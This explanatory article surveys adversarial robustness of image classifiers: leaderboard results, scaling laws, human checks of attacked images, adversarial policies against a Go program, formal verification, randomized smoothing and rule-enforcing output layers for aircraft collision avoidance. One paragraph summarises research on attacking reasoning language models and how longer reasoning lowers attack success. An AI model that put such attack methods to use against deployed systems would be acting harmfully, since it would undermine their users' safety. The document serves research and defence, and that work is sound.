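As of April 2026, the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench. It misclassifies about one in 16 unaltered test images and about one in four under attack. More than half of the gain in robustness since 2017 came in the first two years.

*RobustBench*, a leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients and that make predictions without randomness or an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

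The leaderboard's rules don't catch everything, so for the highest-ranked entries, the best known accuracy listed beside each AutoAttack score matters. Three entries add a component to an adversarially trained network, and the table compares each with the network it started from.

| Original network | Robust accuracy of the original | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
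|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Fourth entry, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Eleventh entry, 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the modified network was less robust than the original under the strongest known attack. The 75.28% quoted earlier as the best CIFAR-10 result is one of these figures. In the first two cases, the stronger attack replaced the added component with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient, the same technique that broke thermometer encoding in 2018.

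Researchers usually test ImageNet at half the budget, 4/255. In mid-2024, the best AutoAttack accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard was about 59.6%. The ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average about 78% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) explains that computing attacks during training makes adversarial training hard to scale, but notes that larger networks had already done well on ImageNet.

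### What the scaling laws predict

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For $N$ parameters and $D$ images of perfect quality, the formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48 .$$

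The loss $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, and a second fit converts it into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, at roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$. Accuracy under AutoAttack is about one point lower. The fit for $L$ has one term that shrinks as the network grows, another that shrinks with more data, and a constant of 0.48. Even an infinitely large network with infinite data would therefore reach only about 90% robust accuracy under PGD.

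Because the exponents are small, both terms shrink slowly with scale. Halving the first requires a network about 18 times larger, and halving the second requires a training set about 20 times larger. Computation grows with the product of network size and training set size, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much.

The ceiling also depends on the quality of the generated images, which the team measured with FID, a score that compares their statistics with those of real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their best generator scored 1.65, which raises the constant in the formula from 0.48 to about 0.56 and lowers the ceiling to about 84%. With images of that quality, the formula predicts a PGD accuracy of 73.6% for their best network. Raising that to 80% would require shrinking the first two terms by a factor of 2.7, which would take about 5,000 times as much computation.

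They estimate that matching people would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time about 3,000 years. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

An extrapolation across nearly nine powers of ten can't be precise. A second formula, which also fitted the results well, has a constant of 0.52, so its ceiling is about 87%. The study also tested only one family of networks, WideResNets, and a better design or training method could follow a different curve. The estimate that the next few points will take a lot of compute is much more reliable, because it stays closer to the measured range.

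According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

### Attacked images that fool people

A ceiling of about 90% could result from a flaw in the formula or in the test. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the altered images and then the originals, rating their confidence each time. GPT-4, a language model that also processes images, classified the altered ones.

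The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, 25% lower than on the originals. If they had been right on every altered image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. GPT-4 got 44% of the altered images right.

The team counted an altered image as valid if two of the four raters chose the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had changed the picture so that the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, such as when a horse now looked like a dog. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks computed with robust networks can change what people see.

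Removing those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The usual benchmark overstates the gap between the network and people, but most of the network's errors are real, since it fails on valid altered versions of 1,902 of the 10,000 test images.

The human accuracy estimates are rough. Three raters from the team that designed the study are a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misclassify some of them even before they are altered. The attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The close match between the human estimate and the formula's ceiling could easily be partly luck.

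### Larger models and more computation per prediction

Wu and colleagues tested whether vision transformers could do better than WideResNets. Earlier attempts had failed on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues blame overfitting, since transformers need a lot of data. With 50 million generated images, a base-size transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy. Training it three times as long raised this to 72.52%, and a larger transformer trained five times as long reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Both figures beat the leaderboard's top entry, though the network wasn't on the leaderboard as of April 2026. The gain in robust accuracy is only 1.3 points, so it doesn't change the conclusions drawn from the scaling laws.

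A defender can also spend more computation on each prediction. The simplest way is to combine a standard network with a robust one, and one such system on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A more elaborate scheme cleans the image several times with a diffusion model and takes a majority vote, but Talluri reports that this didn't save the cleaning defences that had collapsed under attacks that used correctly computed gradients.

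Evidence from language models that reason in text before answering is more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models work for longer on each problem, without adversarial training. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were important exceptions. The history of image defences is a reason for caution. A fixed attack may fail against a longer chain of reasoning because the attack wasn't designed for it.

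### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The largest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows is more than three times as long, in the ℓ2 norm, as the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, and the training objective does not penalise errors on images outside the set used in training.

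Training against one kind of change can give some robustness to others. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ changes and also tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes.) Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into patches. Replacing that first stage with a few convolutional layers made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, even though training had included neither.

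Other changes to an image can make a robust network less accurate than a standard one. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* explains that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs.

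MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. According to Talluri, newer defences have improved the average result, but accuracy under each model's worst attack is below random guessing. On CIFAR-10, giving every image the same label would do better, scoring 10% under any attack. The worst-case result depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, so the models don't necessarily fail against weaker ones. In his own tests of leading models, Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

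A network can be trained against several attacks at once, but each new attack adds to the computation, which is already nine times that of ordinary training. Dai and colleagues later proposed continual robust training, which updates a network when a new attack appears and penalizes the logits to help it keep its earlier robustness. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri points out that the method offers no guarantee against attacks not yet included in training.

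Game-playing programs give a clear example of that problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It won mainly by luring KataGo into mishandling a group of stones that forms a loop.

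KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and retraining the program, and the other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same loop, so the programs had not learned to handle this weakness in general, even from many examples of it.

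## What can be proved about a classifier near a given input?

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction can't change within a stated distance of a given input. It rules out every attack within that distance, including those nobody has tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for the chosen distance. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

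Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, write the problem as a query about a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its input and a condition $Q$ on its output:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(N(x)).$$

A classifier is robust near an image $x^*$ if it gives every image within ε of $x^*$ the same class as $x^*$. A verifier tries to prove this. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete one is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

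### Dividing the lead by the slope

For a linear classifier, computing the certificate takes one division. The cat score from earlier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, so if every colour value changes by at most ε, the score falls by at most 30.72ε. An image with a score of 1 is therefore still classified as a cat if every colour value changes by less than 1/30.72, or about 0.033, which is just over the usual budget of 8/255.

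Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers. They divide the predicted class's lead over a rival class by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink anywhere in the region around the image. If the lead is 2 and no rival can gain more than 4 per unit of ℓ2 distance, the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.5. That rate is hard to find. Using a single rate for the whole input space makes the guaranteed distance too small, because a good classifier's output changes sharply between classes and hardly at all elsewhere. In their experiments, local estimates of the rate were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

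*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues) argues that for ordinary deep networks, the maximum rate at which the score can change is usually too large to guarantee a useful distance, or takes too much computation to find. The paper proposes a design for problems such as spam filtering, where attackers only want spam to be classified as legitimate. The spam score is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of simple features, so it never drops below its tangent, and one gradient calculation gives a distance within which a message classified as spam will stay classified as spam. Messages classified as legitimate get no such guarantee, but spammers have no reason to make legitimate mail look like spam.

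### Checking every case

Most verifiers use the structure of ReLU networks, in which each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of states. Many neurons can't switch within a small region around an image, which rules out most of these combinations, but often too many remain to check.

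Mixed-integer programming hands the search to a general-purpose solver. Suppose a neuron has input $s$, somewhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $h$. With a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1, these inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge s,\qquad h \le u\,a,\qquad h \le s - l(1-a).$$

If the switch $a$ is 0, the output must be 0, and if $a$ is 1, the output must equal $s$. The solver searches for an image within the budget and a setting of the switches that together give a wrong class the highest score. If it proves that none exists, the original image is certified. Logic-based constraint solvers search in a similar way, but use each contradiction to identify combinations of switch states they can skip.

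No known method is fast on every network, and there is a strong reason to doubt that one exists. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that encode a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, so one ReLU can detect the failure:

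$$\max(0,\; C - A - B).$$

The sum of these terms over all the clauses is zero exactly when the choice satisfies every clause. An input of one half could make the sum zero without standing for true or false, so the network also needs to rule out values between 0 and 1. For each variable A, it can compute $\max(0, A) - \max(0, 2A-1)$, which is zero only when A is 0 or 1. One hidden layer is enough to compute all of these terms.

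Verification is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also let us solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

### Pushing an interval through a network

Bound propagation avoids checking cases by tracking a range for each neuron. Consider an "image" of two colour values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both 0.5, and a network with two hidden neurons:

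$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

Let the lead of the correct class over its only rival be $m = h_1 - 2h_2 - 0.5$. The original image has a lead of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1 for each value:

1. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so $h_1$ does too.
3. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2.
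4. The lead is at least $0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$.

The bound is negative, so there is no certificate, even though no adversarial example exists. Step 4 combined the smallest $h_1$, which requires both inputs to be 0.4, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6, and no image can meet both conditions.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Allowing the switch $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact description of a ReLU into a triangle, whose upper edge is the straight line

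$$h \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

For the second neuron this gives $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Substituting it into the lead, along with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, gives

$$m \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.2 - 0.5 \;=\; 2x_2 - 0.7 \;\ge\; 0.1 .$$

The lead stays positive, so the prediction is certified. Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows that intervals certify this image up to about 0.083, while the straight-line bound certifies it up to 0.125, where an adversarial example appears.

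The straight line isn't usually this accurate. In a deep network, each neuron that could be on or off adds some slack, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer. When the bound is too weak, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron off and one with it on. In the example, the lead is at least 0.3 if the second neuron is off and at least 0.1 if it is on. Given enough time, branch and bound settles every query about a ReLU network, but each split can double the work, so the choice of neuron matters. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study strategies that look ahead before choosing a split.

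### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026. It uses a graphics processor to compute straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent and splits neurons where necessary. In the 2025 main track, it settled 2,575 queries, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

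The table lists some of the networks used in 2026, from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Task | Weights and other parameters | Input values | Average time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
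| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 18 queries, and some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers better show how difficult the problem is. They have two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy, and the budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The share of queries a tool solves isn't a certified accuracy, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

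Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025 the organisers counted 55 incorrect results from SobolBox and seven from two other tools. SobolBox sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437, and some tools that had no errors under the stricter rule now had at least one. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

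The cause is rounding. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result, so an image very close to the boundary can get different classes on different hardware. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting inputs even slightly outside the permitted region, because accepting them changes the question. They say this still can't settle the closest cases. They also use problems with known answers to catch faulty verifiers, and in the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that others can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

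### Training a network to be provable

A network is easier to certify if it was trained for that purpose. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the attacks used in adversarial training can underestimate that loss. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) replaces each ReLU with the triangle described above and computes the bound with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. On handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter proved that the trained network's test error was below 5.8% under any attack within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

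Photographs are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2023) reported a certified accuracy of about 63% at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of about 80%. At the usual 8/255, certified accuracy fell to about 35% and clean accuracy to about 53%, so the network misclassified nearly half of unaltered images. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack, but without a proof. Certified networks are less accurate because their training favours weights that are easy to bound as well as robust. Later methods may have improved on these figures, but the gap is very large.

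### Randomized smoothing

A different approach works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. To classify an image:

1. Make many copies and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Classify each noisy copy with the original network, called the base classifier.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

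This defines a new, smoothed classifier. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The vote can't change if the ℓ2 length of the alteration is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean. If σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so

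$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

The proof bounds how quickly the votes can change. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. The winning class loses votes fastest when the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Even then, a move of length $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by only $r/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by the same amount, so the two classes can't tie before $r$ reaches $R$. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it holds even if the base classifier has adversarial examples everywhere.

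Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the engineer estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If the classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 copies to the winning class, she can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.55. Larger radii need far more copies. At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000. If each copy takes a millisecond, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a car approaching a junction.

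The guarantee is also only statistical. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten in every 10,000 certificates would, on average, rely on an overestimated $p_A$, although the prediction may still be stable in those cases.

### Adding a denoiser to an existing classifier

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise noisy images, and most can't. One remedy is to train the classifier with noise. Salman's *Denoised smoothing* describes a 2020 method that instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove the noise from each copy of the image. Smoothing can then be applied to a classifier that is already trained, even a commercial image service that only returns predictions. The team tested the method on four such services.

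The table gives certified accuracy with an ordinary classifier for each dataset. In the black-box version, the team trained the denoiser without access to the classifier. In the white-box version, they could also train the denoiser to keep the classifier's predictions stable.

| Images and ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Black-box denoiser | White-box denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% |
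| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% |

Better denoisers have since increased the share of images that can be certified. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, without retraining either. That is more than twice the white-box figure from 2020. However, diffusion models are slow, and the method has to run one on every noisy copy of an image.

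Randomized smoothing leaves the classifier's weights unchanged but can change the system's predictions, because the system returns the majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The certificate applies only to that vote, so it doesn't cover the original classifier's own answer. More noise allows a larger certified radius but destroys detail, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Stable but wrong

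A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" can be certified at any radius around every image. If a network misclassifies a malignant tumour as benign, a certificate only proves that it would make the same mistake on every altered copy of the scan within the certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only certified predictions that are also correct, but checking this requires a known label, which a new scan doesn't have.

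Each certificate also covers a single input, so the system has to compute a new one for every image it receives, and an attacker may already have altered that image. Even then, if the received image has a certificate with radius ε and the attacker changed it by no more than ε, the original must get the same prediction. Wong and Kolter point out that a system that flags every image without a certificate will therefore catch every adversarial example within the budget. It will also flag some harmless images, and may flag most of them if the network is hard to certify.

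A certificate in one norm may not cover changes measured in another. On a CIFAR-10 image, the smoothing radius of 0.64 guarantees protection against an ℓ∞ change of only $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3 steps out of 255. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the guarantee covers less than half a step. Verifiers can handle more realistic changes if someone can describe them mathematically, but the regions they check are often tiny. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements in a room, including shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 of a degree.

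The usual certificate also doesn't limit changes in confidence. Afzal and colleagues altered a picture of a ship by up to 16/255 and reduced a network's confidence from 96% to 22% without changing the predicted class. A system that ignores low-confidence predictions would have treated the two pictures differently. Afzal and colleagues can express a limit on the drop as part of $Q$ and add a few layers to the network so that existing verifiers can check it. This introduces a small, bounded approximation error.

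## What can be guaranteed about the output for every input?

A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is stable in the area around one input. An engineer can get a weaker guarantee that holds for every input by writing a rule that the output must obey and adding a small program that enforces it after the classifier has run.

The rule has the same form as a verifier's query: whenever the input satisfies a precondition P, the output must satisfy a postcondition Q. The program checks both conditions, and if P holds but Q fails, it replaces the output with one that satisfies Q. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works the same way for networks of any size, and it still works when an attacker has fooled the network.

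### A rule for aircraft

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the logic in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table; together they take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five measurements: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

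Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks. One covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. Its precondition is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 ,$$

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction and ψ the relative heading in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. The intruder is within about 3.4° of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. If $y_0$ is its score, $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the scores of the four turns, and the highest score is best (the original networks use the lowest), this means

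$$y_0 < y_1 \ \text{ or }\ y_0 < y_2 \ \text{ or }\ y_0 < y_3 \ \text{ or }\ y_0 < y_4 .$$

The precondition is narrower than the description suggests. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as one with a heading of 3.12, but the rule covers only the second. It also applies only when the aircraft are less than a second apart, since they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. A strong turn, at 3° per second, would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. The rule is a good test of whether a network behaves sensibly in an obvious case, but it would do little to prevent a collision.

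Using a verifier, Katz and colleagues found that this rule held for all 42 networks they tested, apart from possible rounding errors. They exempted three networks that are used when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that at least two of those three break the rule. This is reasonable because aircraft at different heights can pass safely.

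Some of the other rules did not hold. Thirty-five networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Another failure was a real disagreement with the original table, which the team planned to fix by retraining.

### Checking and correcting

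Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, showed how to enforce such rules, which they call safe-ordering constraints, on any network. The precondition can be anything a program can decide from the input. The postcondition can combine, with "and" and "or", any statements that one class scores lower than another. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules have this form, and the tenth limits the value of a score instead of its rank.

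A self-correcting network is the original network with one extra layer at the end. For each input, the layer does the following:

1. Evaluate every precondition and collect the postconditions that apply.
2. If the scores already satisfy them, return the scores unchanged.
3. Otherwise, list the sets of order requirements that would satisfy them all, and discard any set that contains a loop, such as A below B, B below C and C below A.
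4. If no set is left, abstain.
5. Choose a set, preferring those that allow the network's top class to stay on top.
6. Rearrange the existing scores among the classes to fit the chosen set.

Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the network gives the scores in the second column below. (These scores are invented, because the real networks obey this rule.) Any one of the four comparisons in the postcondition would satisfy it. Here the layer puts the score for "clear of conflict" below the score for "strong left".

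| Advisory | Network's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 9 | 7 |
| Strong left | 7 | 9 |
| Strong right | 5 | 5 |
| Weak left | 3 | 3 |
| Weak right | 2 | 2 |

The advisory is now "strong left". If the layer had used a different comparison, "clear of conflict" would have dropped further, but "strong left" would still have ranked first, because the layer otherwise keeps the network's order. The rule doesn't specify which way to turn, so the direction depends entirely on the network. If the network has ranked the turns wrongly, the aircraft may satisfy the rule and still turn towards the intruder.

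Leino and colleagues prove two main properties. The first is safety, which means that the output satisfies all the rules that apply whenever some order of the classes can, and the layer abstains only when none can. For example, suppose one rule requires class A to score below class B when a measurement is at most 0.5, and another requires the reverse when it is at least 0.5. The rules conflict only at 0.5, so the layer abstains there and returns an output for every other value. An unmanned aircraft can't stop and wait for help, so its designers should check in advance that their rules never conflict.

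The second property is transparency: the layer keeps the network's top class whenever the rules permit it. With $F(x)$ for the original prediction and $F^{\Phi}(x)$ for the corrected one under a set of rules Φ,

$$\text{if some order permitted by } \Phi \text{ puts } F(x) \text{ on top, then } F^{\Phi}(x) = F(x) .$$

Suppose the network scores "weak left" at 900, "strong right" at 500, "weak right" at 300, "strong left" at 140 and "clear of conflict" at 100, but the rules forbid ranking "clear of conflict" last for this input. The layer can move "clear of conflict" to third place and leave "weak left" first. So if the rules always permit the correct class, the layer can never make a right answer wrong.

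A transparent layer also preserves wrong answers that the rule permits. If an attacker changes the network's answer from "strong left" to "strong right", the layer returns "strong right" because the rule permits both.

Correcting the scores for each state doesn't guarantee that the final advisory obeys the rule. ACAS Xu doesn't know exactly where the intruder is, so it averages the scores over several possible states, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, the corrected scores are 9 for "strong left", 8 for "clear of conflict" and 0 for "strong right". In the second, the two turns swap scores. "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the top score in either state, but it has the highest average, 8, compared with 4.5 for each turn. To enforce the rule on the final advisory, an engineer would first have to decide what the precondition means when only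 some of the possible states satisfy it, and then correct the averages.

### Overhead and accuracy

The layer's running time depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network. In the worst case, the layer must check every combination of alternatives, which is about a million sets for ten rules with four alternatives each. In experiments with random rules, however, adding more rules or alternatives hardly slowed the layer down, probably because it usually found a workable set early. The table gives some of the times that Leino and colleagues measured on a graphics processor.

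| Task | Network | Time added per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | 0.26 ms | Under 8 times |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | About 1 million weights | 0.77 ms | About 12 times |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | About 24 million weights | 0.82 ms | About 6 times |

With the correction, all 45 ACAS Xu networks obeyed the nine rules wherever the rules applied, and accuracy on the test inputs was 100%. The original training data isn't public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs for each network, with the original network's answers as the labels. The 100% therefore shows that the correction never changed the top advisory on those inputs, but not that the advisories were right. A rival method, ART, also made every network safe by retraining it to obey the rules, but the retrained networks matched only about 94% of the labels. The test put them at a disadvantage,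 because the labels came from the networks they had replaced.

In another test, a network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The test had 500 rules, each requiring the prediction to stay the same throughout a small region around one chosen input. The original network satisfied 328 of the rules, a retrained one 481 and the corrected one all 500. The corrected network also kept the original accuracy of 99.9%, while the retrained one fell to 96.8%. The layer enforces the rules by storing the 500 regions and their required answers, so it gives no protection outside those regions.

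For CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, the rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of its inputs, and the layer corrected every case. But the network's top prediction determines which group is required, and that prediction may be wrong. If an adversarial change makes the network mistake a leopard for a bus, the layer fills the top five places with vehicles, so "leopard" cannot be among them.

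### Building the rule in during training

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) builds the guarantee into the network, so the system doesn't need to correct its outputs later. The network has a deep part, which turns the input into a list of internal values, and a final linear layer, which turns those values into outputs. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each internal value, and the network clips any value outside them. The final layer therefore only receives values within known limits, however complicated the deep part is.

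For example, suppose clipping keeps a single internal value $z$ between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output, $2z - 1$, must not exceed 0.5. At $z = 1$ the output is 1, so the rule can fail. Lowering the constant from −1 to −1.5 makes the rule hold for every $z$ in this range, and therefore for every input.

After each ordinary weight update in training, the algorithm searches the box for a violation and slightly adjusts the final layer to remove it. At the end of training, it repeats the search and adjustment until it finds no more violations. The box may include values that the deep part never produces, so the algorithm may fix violations that would never have happened, which may reduce accuracy. It could also fail to finish, although it succeeded for every model in the experiments. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave rounding errors for future work.

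They compared SMLE with a system that moves each forbidden output to the nearest permitted one. Both always obeyed the rules, and SMLE was usually slightly less accurate. But in a task where some pairs of labels must never appear together, finding the nearest permitted output made predictions up to about 8,000 times slower, while SMLE only about doubled the prediction time. Leino and colleagues' layer is fast because it only has to reorder the outputs, so the better choice depends on the kind of rule. An ordinary network trained on labels that obeyed the rules had no guarantee of obeying them, and it broke the hardest random rules on more than half of the test inputs.

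Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude rules about local perturbations, which would cover ordinary adversarial examples. An engineer can write such rules for a fixed list of inputs, as with the 500 regions above. But real robustness concerns the inputs the system will receive in use, and the engineer usually doesn't know their distribution. Francobaldi and Lombardi regard this as a limitation of all robustness methods that conflicts especially with their own aim of a full guarantee.

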